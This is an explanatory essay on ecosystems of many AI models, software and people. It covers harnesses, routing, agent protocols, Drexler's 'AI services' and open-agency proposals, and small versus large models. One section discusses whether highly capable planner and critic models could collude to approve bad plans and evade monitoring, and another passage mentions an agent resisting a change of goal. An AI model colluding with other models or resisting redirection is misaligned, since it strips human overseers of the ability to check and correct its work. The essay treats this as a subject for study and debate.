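# AI Ecosystems of Many Different Models, Software and People

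## What an ecosystem of AI systems is made of

An AI ecosystem consists of many AI models, conventional programs and people that exchange work and affect one another. The models and programs belong to several owners. A bank's fraud detector, a shop's ordering assistant, the chatbot on a customer's phone and the clerk who handles the customer's complaint can all be part of the same ecosystem. Many discussions of advanced AI instead assume the single-model view, in which one general model, or a few nearly identical ones, will do most AI work. People disagree about which of these will happen and which would be better, and they often confuse the two questions.

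AI today includes many kinds of systems. *The myth of the monolith* (Kerry and Mishra, 2025), a study for the Brookings Institution, sorted a public dataset of more than 20,000 machine-learning tasks and found that language models are only one part of a field that also includes protein folding, weather forecasting, robot control and medical imaging. But the dataset covers what researchers benchmark, not what companies use. Kerry and Mishra report that companies increasingly use general-purpose generative tools for jobs, such as fraud detection, that separate specialised systems used to do. They think the general model is becoming the front end, with specialised systems still working behind it. They may be right, but the current variety of systems may not last.

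### The parts

A model is a trained function that takes in text, images or video and produces an output. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and people usually state a model's size as its number of parameters. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by Belcak and colleagues, instead separates small from large by hardware. It counts a language model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and runs there fast enough to serve one user, and as large otherwise. By that definition, most models under 10 billion parameters were small in 2025, and that threshold should rise as laptops and phones improve.

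Small models do well at narrow, repetitive work: pulling a date out of a letter, filling in a form, calling a program with the right arguments. Engineers can retrain one for a single job and a single output format in a few hours of processor time, and each call costs less. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) found that success at calling other programs depends more on correct arguments and strict formatting than on parameter count. Large models are still better at open-ended work. Sharma and Mehta list long synthesis across many subjects, questions that need wide knowledge a search cannot supply, repairs across a large codebase, and safety-critical judgement in cases unlike the training data. Belcak and colleagues, who favour small models, list as one objection to their case the considerable evidence that the larger of two models from the same generation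 is better at general language understanding.

Neither small nor large models suit every job. AIhub's *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (2024), by researchers at Berkeley, gives two examples that still illustrate this, although the models in them are old. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, used small models because the best ones cost too much for that purpose. Someone who wants a correct legal opinion, however, would gladly pay dollars instead of the cents that a call to GPT-4 cost.

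Models also differ in ownership, whatever their size. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it. An insurer that does so can keep medical records on its own machines, retrain the model, and go on using the same version for years. But it needs staff who can run the model, and the maker cannot recall a faulty copy. A proprietary model is available only through its owner's service. The buyer gets maintenance and, at present, the best performance, but the owner sets the price and can change or withdraw the model. Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for shared standards, told a Tokyo conference in September 2026 that open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi were catching up fast with the Claude and GPT families. The Japanese technology site @IT reported his talk in *「48ドルの返金が4800ドルに」 AIエージェントの暴走を止める、本番運用の勘所* (the title begins "A $48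 refund becomes $4,800").

The refund in that title shows what deterministic software is good and bad at. Deterministic software is conventional code that gives the same output for the same input, such as a rule check, a database or a program that verifies mathematical proofs. A rule that caps a payment will cap it every time, and an auditor can read the rule. But code handles only the cases its programmers foresaw, and it processes a wrong number in the right format like any other number. Angie Jones, also of the foundation, asked the Tokyo audience to imagine a customer owed $48 for a parcel that never came. The order record correctly held 4,800 cents, but the model dropped the unit when it called the refund program, and the program paid out $4,800. The code's arithmetic was correct. Comparing the refund with the price of the order would have caught the mistake, but someone would have had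 to think of that check beforehand.

Jones held the team responsible for what the model did, which largely explains why people remain part of the ecosystem. A person can hold a licence, sign a decision and be taken to court. People also know things that nobody wrote down, can visit the flooded kitchen, and sometimes notice that a case fits none of the categories. But they are slow and expensive, and they read the two-hundredth file of the day less carefully than the first.

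### An insurance claim, step by step

Suppose a homeowner claims $18,400 for a kitchen ruined by a burst pipe. She sends the insurer a form, photographs, a builder's estimate and a plumber's report.

1. A small open-weight model on the insurer's own machines reads the documents and extracts the policy number, the date of the damage, the stated cause and the sums, in a fixed format.
2. Coded rules look up the policy. It was in force on the date; it carries a $1,000 deductible, the part the homeowner bears herself, and a $15,000 limit for water damage. $18,400 less $1,000 is $17,400, so the limit applies and the most the insurer can owe is $15,000.
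3. The policy covers sudden bursts but not slow leaks, and the plumber's report mentions old corrosion. A large proprietary model compares the report with the photographs and the homeowner's account, and drafts an assessment that points to the evidence on each side.
4. A human adjuster reads the draft, telephones the plumber, and decides.

A compound system is a set of models, programs and human steps that one operator has joined to do a task. The Berkeley article carried by AIhub defines the term more loosely, as a system of "multiple interacting components", such as several calls to models, search tools or other programs. It contrasts this with a bare model, which only predicts the next piece of text. Including human steps and a single operator in the definition makes it easier to ask later who is in charge.

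The system needs an orchestrator to split the claim into tasks, assign them and combine the results. The orchestrator can be a model or an ordinary program. The insurer may also want a router, which sends each request to one of several models. Plain burst-pipe claims might go to the small model and claims with a disputed cause to the large one. Sharma and Mehta describe the router's task as picking the model with the lowest sum of expected risk and cost.

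A cascade also chooses among models, but it does so after seeing an answer. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes it as querying models one after another until a response is reliable enough. In the insurer's case, the small model extracts the fields first. A program then checks that the policy number exists and that the items on the estimate add up to the total. If either check fails, a more expensive model reads the documents again; otherwise the claim moves on. Sharma and Mehta sketch a version in which a small checking model tries to repair the faulty answer before the large model takes over. A router can mistake a hard request for an easy one and send it to a weak model, while a cascade can pass along an error its check does not cover, such as a plausible but wrong date. A cascade also means paying for two models whenever a check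 fails. Engineers can combine the two methods. In what the survey calls cascade routing, the system picks the best next model at each step and may skip some models.

The large model in step 3 could also have a few tools, such as a search of earlier claims, a weather archive and a way to request more photographs. If it runs in a loop, taking an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next action, it is an agent. The software around the model is its harness, which controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its notes, when checks run, how the system recovers from failures and when it must stop (*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, 2026). The documentation of Anthropic's programming agent states, "Claude Code is the harness, and Claude is the model inside it" (quoted in *What makes a harness a harness*, 2026). *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study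 of the source code of eleven such systems, dates the first use of the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026.

Gilbert said in a Tokyo keynote that the harness matters more than the model, since the same model in a different harness can produce a completely different result on the same task. He gave no measurements to support this. If he is even roughly right, a test score measures a model and its harness together, and comparisons between "a single model" and "a system" need care because the single model usually has a system around it already.

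### Who directs whom

The insurer's four steps run in a fixed order because a program runs them, but a model could direct them instead. Belcak and colleagues distinguish these two arrangements. In what they call language model agency, a model talks to the user and decides which tools to call and when. In code agency, a dedicated control program directs every interaction and calls on models for particular language tasks, though a model may still talk to the user.

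If a model directed the water-damage claim, it would receive the whole file and choose its own next step. It might see the word "corrosion" and ask for a second plumber's opinion before anyone had worked out the limit, which could be sensible. It might also never call the rule check. The coded sequence cannot skip the check, but a claim of a kind nobody planned for will stall or be processed incorrectly.

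The choice also determines how much the operator needs a large model. Belcak and colleagues suggest that where a model directs the work, it should be a large one with small ones under it, while under code agency every model could in principle be a small specialist. In practice, a small model may not be enough for step 3 of the claim, where the evidence is hard to judge whether a model or code directs the work.

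Most operators will presumably mix the two, letting an agent investigate freely within step 3 but allowing only the fixed program around it to release money. *What makes a harness a harness* similarly recommends checking the agent's claims against the actual state of affairs and letting ordinary code run the sensitive parts.

### One operator or many owners

So far the insurer has owned or rented every part, so it can inspect the logs, replace a model or shut the whole system down. In an open ecosystem, the homeowner might send the claim through her own AI assistant, while the builder's agent negotiates the estimate and a weather company's agent supplies the rainfall records. The work looks much the same, but nobody is in charge of all of it. The insurer can't read the instructions the builder gave its agent, and if the agents settle on an inflated price, no single operator has the full record.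 Results from a compound system with one operator don't automatically apply to an open ecosystem, because that operator could test the parts together before using them.

Parts with different owners need a common way to find and call one another, and two protocols now provide most of it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to other agents. Under A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and hands over a task. With a shared standard, 10 agents and 50 tools need 60 connections, one each, whereas connecting every agent to every tool separately could take 500. Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025 with contributions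 from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. A2A moved there in August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

The figures on use come from the protocols' sponsors. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, four times the level at the start of the year, and over 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory. Downloads are better evidence of developers' interest than of work done. For A2A, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporting organisations in April, and the Agentic AI Foundation gave the same figure in August. Supporting a standard can involve very little, so the foundation's concrete cases are better evidence. For instance, Tencent's WeChat is adopting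 A2A so that the assistant on a Huawei phone can start messages and calls inside the app, an arrangement in which one company's software passes work to another's.

Even when a protocol is open and nobody is in charge of the whole ecosystem, companies can have a great deal of control over how agents use their services. In November 2026 Google announced that AI agents must reach Gmail, Drive and its other office services through Google's own MCP servers or its command-line tool. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reported that enforcement starts on 1 February 2027. Conventional applications may keep their existing connections. Google will also require a user's confirmation before an agent sends an email or changes who can see a file.

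### What will happen, and what would be good

Whether such an ecosystem will arise and whether it would be good are separate questions. Belcak and colleagues mix them. They say they are not making a recommendation and present the shift to small models as a necessary consequence of costs and abilities, but a few paragraphs later they describe the same shift as a "moral ought". Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, separate the questions more clearly. They consider it highly plausible that human-level general ability will first appear across a network of agents, none of which has it alone ("patchwork AGI"), and they regard this mainly as a danger to prepare for.

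There are four competing views of what AI systems will be made of. The researcher Eric Drexler expects advanced AI to come as a set of bounded services and wants people to choose among the plans those services produce. Advocates of specialisation argue that many models, each fitted to its job, will perform better and cost less than one model that does everything. Others expect general models to improve until specialised models and most of the software around them are no longer worth the trouble. Tomašev and colleagues expect a network of agents and worry that agents that are each safe alone may still do harm together.

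## The case for AI as services, with people choosing

Eric Drexler became known for his work on nanotechnology and later worked on AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Between 2016 and 2018 he circulated a series of documents among AI safety researchers. Many of these researchers pictured advanced AI as a single agent that pursues its own goals, improves itself and escapes human control, a picture popularized by Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) collected the documents and proposed starting instead from how people produce AI, what it does for them, and what it will make possible.

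Drexler uses the term "comprehensive AI services" for a growing collection of AI systems, each doing a bounded task, that together could eventually do nearly anything people want done, and do it better than people can. He offers this as both a forecast and a recommendation.

### Research that speeds itself up

The usual story of runaway AI goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1966 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers imagined this feedback loop inside one agent that rewrites itself, while Drexler places it in the research process. He reasons that if AI will eventually automate every human task, that includes the tasks of AI research. This happens piece by piece, and each automated piece speeds up work on the others.

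Automating AI research does not require a machine that improves itself. Designing a chip, writing a training algorithm and building a benchmark are loosely connected jobs, and none requires a system that is good at everything. By 2017 researchers were already using automated search to find better network structures, although people still had to define what to search through. Drexler argues that combining all these jobs in one agent would not make any of them simpler. The agent would need the same research skills plus the ability to act independently, so it would be harder to build and would add little of value. People may build such agents anyway. In his scheme agents are among the products of AI research, some useful and some dangerous, and research can proceed without them.

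He also separates learning from competence. A person learns by doing the job, but a developer can train a system, freeze it and release the same version to a million users. The developer can then use their pooled experience to improve the next version, as when a carmaker trains its next driving system on the journeys of the whole fleet. A frozen system is also much easier to test before release than one that keeps changing itself.

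### Bounded tasks and general capability

Drexler's favourite example of a service is translation, where the task ends once the system has translated the text. A translation system would do better if its training had covered physics, history and psychology, so it might come to know more about the world than any person. But training that rewards good, quick translations would favour using that knowledge only to translate. Gathering money or resisting shutdown would only waste processor time. Bostrom had argued that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and Drexler points out that this includes small goals with a deadline.

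General capability then comes from the whole collection of services, including the service of making new ones. Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres and nothing suitable exists. Development services would interpret the request, ask the hospital questions, suggest designs, build and test the software, and monitor its performance. The collection could meet any request of this kind, although no single system in it could. Tomašev and colleagues worry about something similar, which they call patchwork AGI.

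Drexler also worries about AI, but less about what AI systems might choose to do, a problem he thinks is relatively tractable. AI services could help people build dangerous agents, strengthen criminals and produce addictive products. He expects conventional harms such as abuse and economic disruption to arrive sooner than most people think, because automated research would speed up everything.

### Building a factory with an open agency

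After large language models arrived, Drexler wrote an essay on how people might use them for big undertakings. In his open agency model, separate systems propose, evaluate and carry out plans, and people direct the whole. He thinks the model suits jobs such as building a factory. Suppose a company wants to make heat pumps, has $300 million to spend and needs the factory open within three years.

The company gives the goal, budget and deadline to several generative models, or to one model many times. It gets back perhaps thirty plans with different sites, suppliers and layouts, and throws most of them away, as people do with most of what generative models produce. If the directors decide on a smaller factory, they write a new prompt. An agent built to pursue the original goal might resist the change.

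Other models evaluate the plans. One checks whether the local grid can supply the site, another looks for costs that a plan leaves out, and another predicts what the neighbours will think of the lorries. The company wants these critics to be as independent of the planners as possible. It can also reject any plan that is too poorly explained to check, which gives it some protection against plans with hidden purposes.

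The directors then read the three surviving plans and the objections to each, and pick one. In his 2023 essay *Role Architectures*, Drexler calls choice "a human function", with AI systems helping to evaluate and explain. His scheme depends on the directors doing more than approving whichever plan is listed first.

Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan by ordering steel, scheduling crews and writing control software. Each has its own budget and deadline, and works in steps small enough for the company to stop the work. Separate systems audit the work by comparing invoices and inspection reports with the plan, and send their findings to the managers. If the foundations are 20 percent over budget by month six, the company revises the plan. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, remarks that sensible plans always include plans for revising them, so accepting correction is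 an ordinary part of the job.

This arrangement resembles the way people already build factories, with architects, surveyors, a board, contractors and auditors, and Drexler counts the resemblance in his favour. Companies that adopt AI gradually tend to move towards it without following any theory. Drexler makes an exception for narrow, fast tasks such as driving or board games, where a single agent may be efficient and harmless.

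Drexler warns that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so the open agency is not a proposal for many weak tools. One very capable model could fill every role in the factory project. His case therefore doesn't depend, as Belcak and colleagues' does, on small or specialised models being good enough.

Drexler argues in *Role Architectures* that having one model that can fill all the roles, and even help to design them, is no reason to give up the transparency of dividing the work. A new role may need only a new prompt, and a cross-check means paying for processor time instead of a salary. Because the company limits what depends on any one answer, it can use models that usually do roughly what people intend but occasionally make serious mistakes.

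### What language models changed

When Drexler reviewed his 2019 thesis four years later, he thought its abstract structure had held up well. But he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and instead a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He took this as a sign that general ability makes specialisation easier, since a developer can fit one broad model to many jobs by prompting or further training.

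He conceded more about agents. In 2019 he had argued that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services. Language models showed how one system could have broad abilities, and he accepted that this weakened the argument significantly but not decisively. General agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them, though he saw little need for them. He wrote that language models have no goals of their own by default but can play the part of an agent that does, including a malicious one. One of his forecasts had come true, because language models could predict what people would approve of, and other systems could consult those predictions before acting.

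Drexler is more confident in his later overview, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he writes that systems with many components have become dominant and orchestration central. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees at least in part. In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) credits Drexler with seeing before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services, not as one inscrutable independent agent.

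That credit seems fair, but the forecast has become harder to prove wrong. If one large model in ten roles counts as ten services, a world where a single company's model handles most tasks fits the thesis nearly as well as a world of thousands of different models. Drexler's record as a forecaster is also mixed. A reader commenting on *how and why to read drexler on ai*, a guide to his work, recalled that in 1995 Drexler had expected molecular assemblers and uploaded minds by 2026, but also credited him with a 1986 prediction of a worldwide hypertext system.

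### Could the systems collude?

The factory's directors rely on critics to report bad plans. If the planners and critics were all far more capable than people, and all had aims that people would reject, they might collude to approve a bad plan. Drexler argues that such collusion is fragile. He says Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts a section of the 2019 report, argues that collusion is easier among a few similar systems that communicate freely and deal with one another repeatedly, especially if the scheme can still work when a few of them refuse. Collusion is harder among many different systems with opposed tasks, little communication and no shared history, where a single refusal can ruin the scheme. Engineers have ordinary reasons to prefer the conditions that make collusion harder,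 because varied proposals lead to better answers and independent critics catch more mistakes. People could then get trustworthy answers from a group of systems even if they wouldn't trust any one of them alone.

Critics reply that very capable systems would find a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain. The systems might not even need to communicate, since each could predict how the others would reason and act on that prediction. The critics also argue that anyone who sets up incentives for the systems to betray one another is betting that they have no better option, even though the systems are better than people at finding options. Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach takes something like a theorem, and that his critics were making general remarks about "smart entities". He also thinks they assume minds with lasting goals, whereas he means systems that perform tasks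 at a very high level.

Neither side has proved its case. Some people who find Drexler's argument convincing still think that preventing collusion requires careful design and a large group of systems. They expect that collusion would be almost certain with only two very capable systems.

The conditions also fit awkwardly with other parts of Drexler's scheme. Putting one model in every role is cheap, but it gives up much of the variety that makes collusion hard. He thinks developers can restore that variety through training and prompting, but only experiments can show whether a planner and a critic made from the same model differ enough. Somebody also has to impose the limits on communication. The factory's owner can do that inside a compound system, but nobody can do it in an open ecosystem.

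### Too weak or too dangerous

The safety researcher Richard Ngo talked with Drexler several times before publishing his objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed with much of Drexler's case, including that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he saw a dilemma further ahead. Services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

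He gave his own essay as an example of the second difficulty. To write it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in his head and revise that impression as he went. He could not see how to split that work between a service that understands ideas and another that writes essays. He added that systems that learn their own internal structure were already outperforming systems whose parts people had specified.

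Language models have largely answered the example, since one capable model can write the whole essay as a single bounded task and another can criticise the draft. On the point about learned structure, Drexler separates how engineers build a model from how people use it. He accepts machine learning's "bitter lesson", that simple general methods have repeatedly beaten elaborate hand-made designs, as a lesson about building models. But he argues that it doesn't follow that a complicated project should have a simple workflow, and that even a universal model would need different prompts for different jobs.

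This is a good reply to half of the dilemma. But it works by making each service powerful, so the case now depends entirely on the other half, which is making powerful services safe.

Ngo also worried about whatever coordinates the services. Combining them for unfamiliar tasks would take a broad understanding of the world and long-term planning, and a coordinator with its own goals could use all the other services as tools. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too, which would return them to their disagreement, which they did not settle, about whether the divided version could compete. Drexler's 2023 review gives Ngo some support, because Drexler expected the services that interpret people's wishes and direct other models to become the functional equivalent of general agents. He thought they would still be easier to monitor and correct than a single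 unified agent.

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep very capable AI under control, gave a starker version of the dilemma. He wrote that either the separate services lack the core of intelligence and are too weak to matter, or one of them has enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of alignment, which is getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. He attributed the opposing case to an "Imaginary Eric" and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one.

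Drexler replied that Soares had misread him by confusing the features of the services model with the argument about collusion, which doesn't assume any limit on how intelligent the components are. Drexler accepts that a component may be very powerful and untrustworthy, and relies on the other components to contain it. His reply clears up the misreading but doesn't resolve the disagreement, since anyone who expects powerful systems to collude will still consider even one dangerous component unacceptable.

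Soares also expects that, even if people with limited, separate systems could eventually make the world safe, somebody else's unrestricted system would become overwhelmingly capable before they finished. Drexler answers that people could use bounded systems to prepare defences first. They disagree about the speed of AI progress and the strength of defence, and redesigning the services would not resolve that disagreement.

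### How large would the services be?

The economist Robin Hanson was friendlier to Drexler. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he noted that most of Drexler's critics agreed with Drexler that people can see and control what passes between services more easily than what happens inside them. They disagreed about how large the services would be. If efficiency favours a few services that each cover an enormous range of tasks, most of what matters will happen inside them, out of sight.

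Hanson compares this with Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. Many people still find that plausible, but according to Hanson most scholars now do not. A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when a useful contract with a supplier is hard to write. Otherwise buying is usually more efficient, which keeps firms from growing without limit. He expects large AI systems to have plenty of internal structure for similar reasons. For those who fear huge providers, he suggests removing the rules that favour big technology firms, such as taxes and regulations on exchanges between companies but not within them.

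The analogy is useful, but a company that moves into a new trade has to hire and manage more people, whereas a general model can take on a new task with a new prompt. Language models turned out to be lumpier than the 2019 report had led readers to expect, as Drexler's own review shows. He can still argue that a model with wide abilities need not have wide authority. The same model can plan the factory in one session and check an invoice in another, without access to the bank account in either. Hanson's question then becomes whether companies will keep that authority divided when combining it would save them money, and that remains open.

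### Waiting for people

The most practical objection is that this approach takes too long. Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson quotes, considered the example of curing cancer. Drexler wants people to break the task into narrower goals, with AI help, and check that each is compatible with human welfare. McCluskey thought this checking might delay a cure by hours or months compared with using a single agent. He had no realistic example in which the delay would give people a strong reason to choose the agent, but he found the cancer case close enough to be unsettling.

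Drexler's reply depends on the kind of decision. In the 2019 report he grants that markets and battlefields reward fast reactions, and that people will hand tactical control to AI there despite the risks. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and depend less on speed, so people have time to consider advice. He would also let basic research run fast with little human guidance. Applications for people need more guidance, but it is useful because it's how developers find out what to build.

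For the heat-pump factory this seems right. A week of deliberation by the directors adds little time to a three-year project, and they don't have to approve every order for steel. Defenders of the open agency say the same approach works for much finer work, because other AI systems can check the individual steps while people decide on the plan. One defender guessed that the checking would take ten to twenty times the computing cost of a single model. A company that would have to pay for a serious mistake might accept that expense, but a competitor might skip the checks if it expects to escape the consequences.

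The harder case is a company whose rivals no longer wait for their directors to make decisions. Ngo imagined a chief executive who can't improve on one AI system's strategic advice or another's execution of it. Eventually the company has no commercial reason to keep her. It joins the systems together and gives the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and, by Ngo's account, considers it more relevant than other threats. They disagreed about how likely it is, because Drexler sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to machines and Ngo sees a great deal.

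## The case that many specialised models will outdo one

Drexler's scheme still works if one model fills every role. Other writers go further and claim that many different models will do better than any single one. They make two arguments, which people often treat as one, though either could be right without the other. The first is that a system that gives each routine job to a small model trained for it should use less computing, and so cost less, without performing worse. The second is that different models working on the same hard problem will find answers that none of them would find alone, although running several models on one problem uses more computing.

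### Small models for routine calls

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues argue for dividing work among models. They claim that small models are powerful enough for the language work in agents, suit agents better in daily operation, and are necessarily cheaper for the vast majority of calls.

"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" cites test results to show that small models are powerful enough. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on common-sense reasoning and code generation, and ran about 15 times as fast. Salesforce's xLAM-2, with 8 billion, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. These models are old now, and some of the comparisons were between a new small model and a large one from two years earlier. Large models have also improved since. But a small model only has to be good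 enough for its job, and a job like reading a date off a form doesn't get harder over time.

The claim about daily operation is based on how agents use models. An agent needs little of what a general model can do, and its builder writes long prompts to confine the model to a narrow task. The code around the model needs output in the same format every time, and a model trained only on that format is less likely to produce another. Engineers can also use the record of each call to train a better specialist.

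"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" reports that serving a model of 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one of 70 to 175 billion. The paper's contact addresses are at Nvidia, and two of its example model families are Nvidia's own. Nvidia sells chips for both large and small models, so it's hard to tell whether it would gain from a shift to small ones. Each call could need fewer chips, but people could also make many more calls.

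### Replacing the large model

Belcak and colleagues also describe how to convert an agent. Suppose the insurer with the burst-pipe claim had started with a large model for everything.

1. The insurer logs every call its agent makes, apart from conversations with customers. The log holds the prompts, the answers and the contents of tool calls.
2. Once it has 10,000 to 100,000 examples, it removes names, medical details and other sensitive data.
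3. A clustering program groups similar calls. One group might be extracting fields from plumbers' reports, another summarising adjusters' notes.
4. For each group, engineers choose one or more small models by ability, licence and memory needs.
5. They train each small model on the examples from its group, sometimes by having it imitate the large model's answers.
6. They retrain the small models and the router from time to time as the claims change.

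The large model therefore comes first, and the small model is often trained on its outputs. A small model trained this way may copy the large model's mistakes, which is a problem if the insurer later wants to use one to check the other.

Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could take over 60 percent of the model calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40 percent in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70 percent in Cradle, which operates programs through screenshots and simulated clicks. They based these estimates on what the calls are for, and report no runs with small models swapped in. The remaining calls are the hard ones, such as planning and recovering from unexpected errors, so an agent could use small models for 60 percent of its calls and still depend on a large model for its success.

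The usual objection is that a larger model of the same generation will do better even at narrow tasks. Advocates of specialised models reply that scaling studies ignore extra training for a single task and hold the architecture fixed, although small models may work best with a different one. They add that a small model can reason for longer with the same compute, and that an agent hardly needs any better grasp of abstract meaning a large model may have once the problem has been broken into simple pieces.

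These replies show that a small model might become reliable enough, which is all the thesis requires. They don't show that it would beat a large model, which can also have extra training and more time to reason. But the reply about simple pieces relies on something competent to break the work into those pieces, and in the proposed scheme that may well be a large model.

Belcak and colleagues concede more on economics. A specialised model sits idle when no work of its kind comes in, while a provider can keep a general model busy with everybody's requests. A company that runs its own models must also pay people to maintain them. Belcak and colleagues consider the question unsettled, though they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help. That concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that small models are *necessarily* cheaper. They also accept that large models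 may keep their head start, since the industry has already put an estimated $57 billion into the cloud infrastructure that serves them.

The thesis would fail if working agents completed fewer tasks after engineers switched them to small models, or if wages and idle machines cost as much as the switch saved. It would also be weaker if companies still sent routine calls to large models after good tools for running small ones had become common, because inertia would no longer explain the choice.

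### Specialised systems for valuable work

*Does one large model rule them all?* (Raghu, Schmidt and Zaharia, 2023) made an earlier version of the argument, which ranked all the work AI could do by value. It predicted that specialised systems would do the most valuable work and general models would do the long tail of less valuable tasks, such as sorting requests to a customer-support bot. Belcak and colleagues would instead give that sorting to a small model.

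Raghu and colleagues argue that every gain in quality matters in valuable work, and that the gaps in quality differ from one kind of work to another. If a much better general model appeared, a carmaker would add it to its self-driving system as another component. Engineers would find gaps through testing, fix them with parts made for driving, and might end up replacing the general model. Companies with valuable private data would also rather build their own systems than share the data. But Raghu and colleagues accept that a few very expensive general models could survive if costs rose tenfold and usefulness rose in proportion.

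Their first example of valuable work was coding assistants. Claude Code, a current coding assistant, is a general model in a specialised harness, so whether it fits the prediction depends on how much of its work one attributes to the harness.

### Many models on one problem

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, University of Pennsylvania philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that AI developers misunderstand how intellectual progress happens. Developers build, rank and market single models, but in their view breakthroughs mostly come from communities whose members think differently from one another.

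Diverse communities search more widely, because one researcher's method may work where another's has stalled. Watson and Crick needed Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data to work out the structure of DNA. Diverse communities are also slower to settle on an answer. In the 1950s an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers, and most researchers settled on excess acid. A few held on to the bacterial hypothesis, and decisive evidence for it came in 1984. A diverse community can also pursue safe and risky research at the same time. The Wright brothers could gamble on powered flight while most others kept to safer research, but it is hard for one person or one model to do both.

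The ulcer story is also evidence against this case, since a community of many independent people held the wrong view for about thirty years. Singer and Garzino Demo could answer that a more uniform community might never have corrected it. They also expect groups of AI models to have an easier time than groups of people, because models don't fall out with one another and can pursue many approaches in parallel. Experiments are needed to show whether teams of agents really coordinate that easily.

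Singer and Garzino Demo don't count a "mixture of experts" as many models. In this design, which lots of current models use, an internal router sends each piece of text to a few sections of one network. The two exclude this design because developers train all the sections together and the sections share the same blind spots. They also don't think it is enough to ask a model to criticise its own work, since a model with no information about some chemical reaction will miss the same thing when it reviews its answer.

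Yet they also recommend prompting one model to reason as an economist and again as a political theorist, and say this brings the benefits of diversity without a second model. It's hard to hold both positions, because the gap in the model's knowledge of chemistry remains whichever role it plays. The case for using several models is stronger when they have different training data and architectures, provided they fail on different things.

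How the models are organised also matters, because in a hierarchy a cautious managing agent might reject a strange idea before anyone could develop it. For innovation, Singer and Garzino Demo therefore prefer a loose ecosystem, in which separate groups pursue their own hypotheses and then check one another's finished results. An operator could imitate this inside a compound system, but would have to avoid cutting the projects that looked least promising.

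### Does diversity beat ability?

Singer and Garzino Demo support their argument with a theorem from Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). The theorem concerns a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value V, and one best solution, x*. A problem solver is a rule φ that starts at a solution x and stops at φ(x), which is never worse than x. If it starts again from φ(x), it stays there. Members of a group can take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can move. A solver's ability is the average value it reaches over all starting points.

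Hong and Page then assume three things:

- *Difficulty:* every solver fails to reach x* from at least one starting point.
- *Diversity:* for every solution other than x*, at least one solver moves on from it.
- *Uniqueness:* exactly one solver has the highest ability.

Suppose we draw solvers at random from this population, allowing repeats and giving every solver some chance of being picked. The theorem states that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N₁ < N, such that N₁ solvers drawn at random do better together than the best N₁ out of N drawn at random.

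A small example shows why. Take four engine designs worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three solvers.

| Solver | Starts at 1 | Starts at 2 | Starts at 3 | Starts at 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.75 |

Solver A is the best but gets stuck at design 3, and only C, the worst, can move on from there. If we draw ten solvers at random, with each type equally likely, the group has about a 96 percent chance of containing both A and C. Groups with both always reach design 4, so the average score over all random groups is about 3.99. If we instead draw a hundred and keep the best ten, those will almost certainly all be copies of A, which get stuck in the same place and score 3.75.

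The result depends on having more than one copy of each solver. With only one of each, a team of the two best individual solvers, A and B, scores 3.75. The three possible pairs score 3.75, 4 and 3.5, so a pair picked at random also averages 3.75, and diversity gives no advantage.

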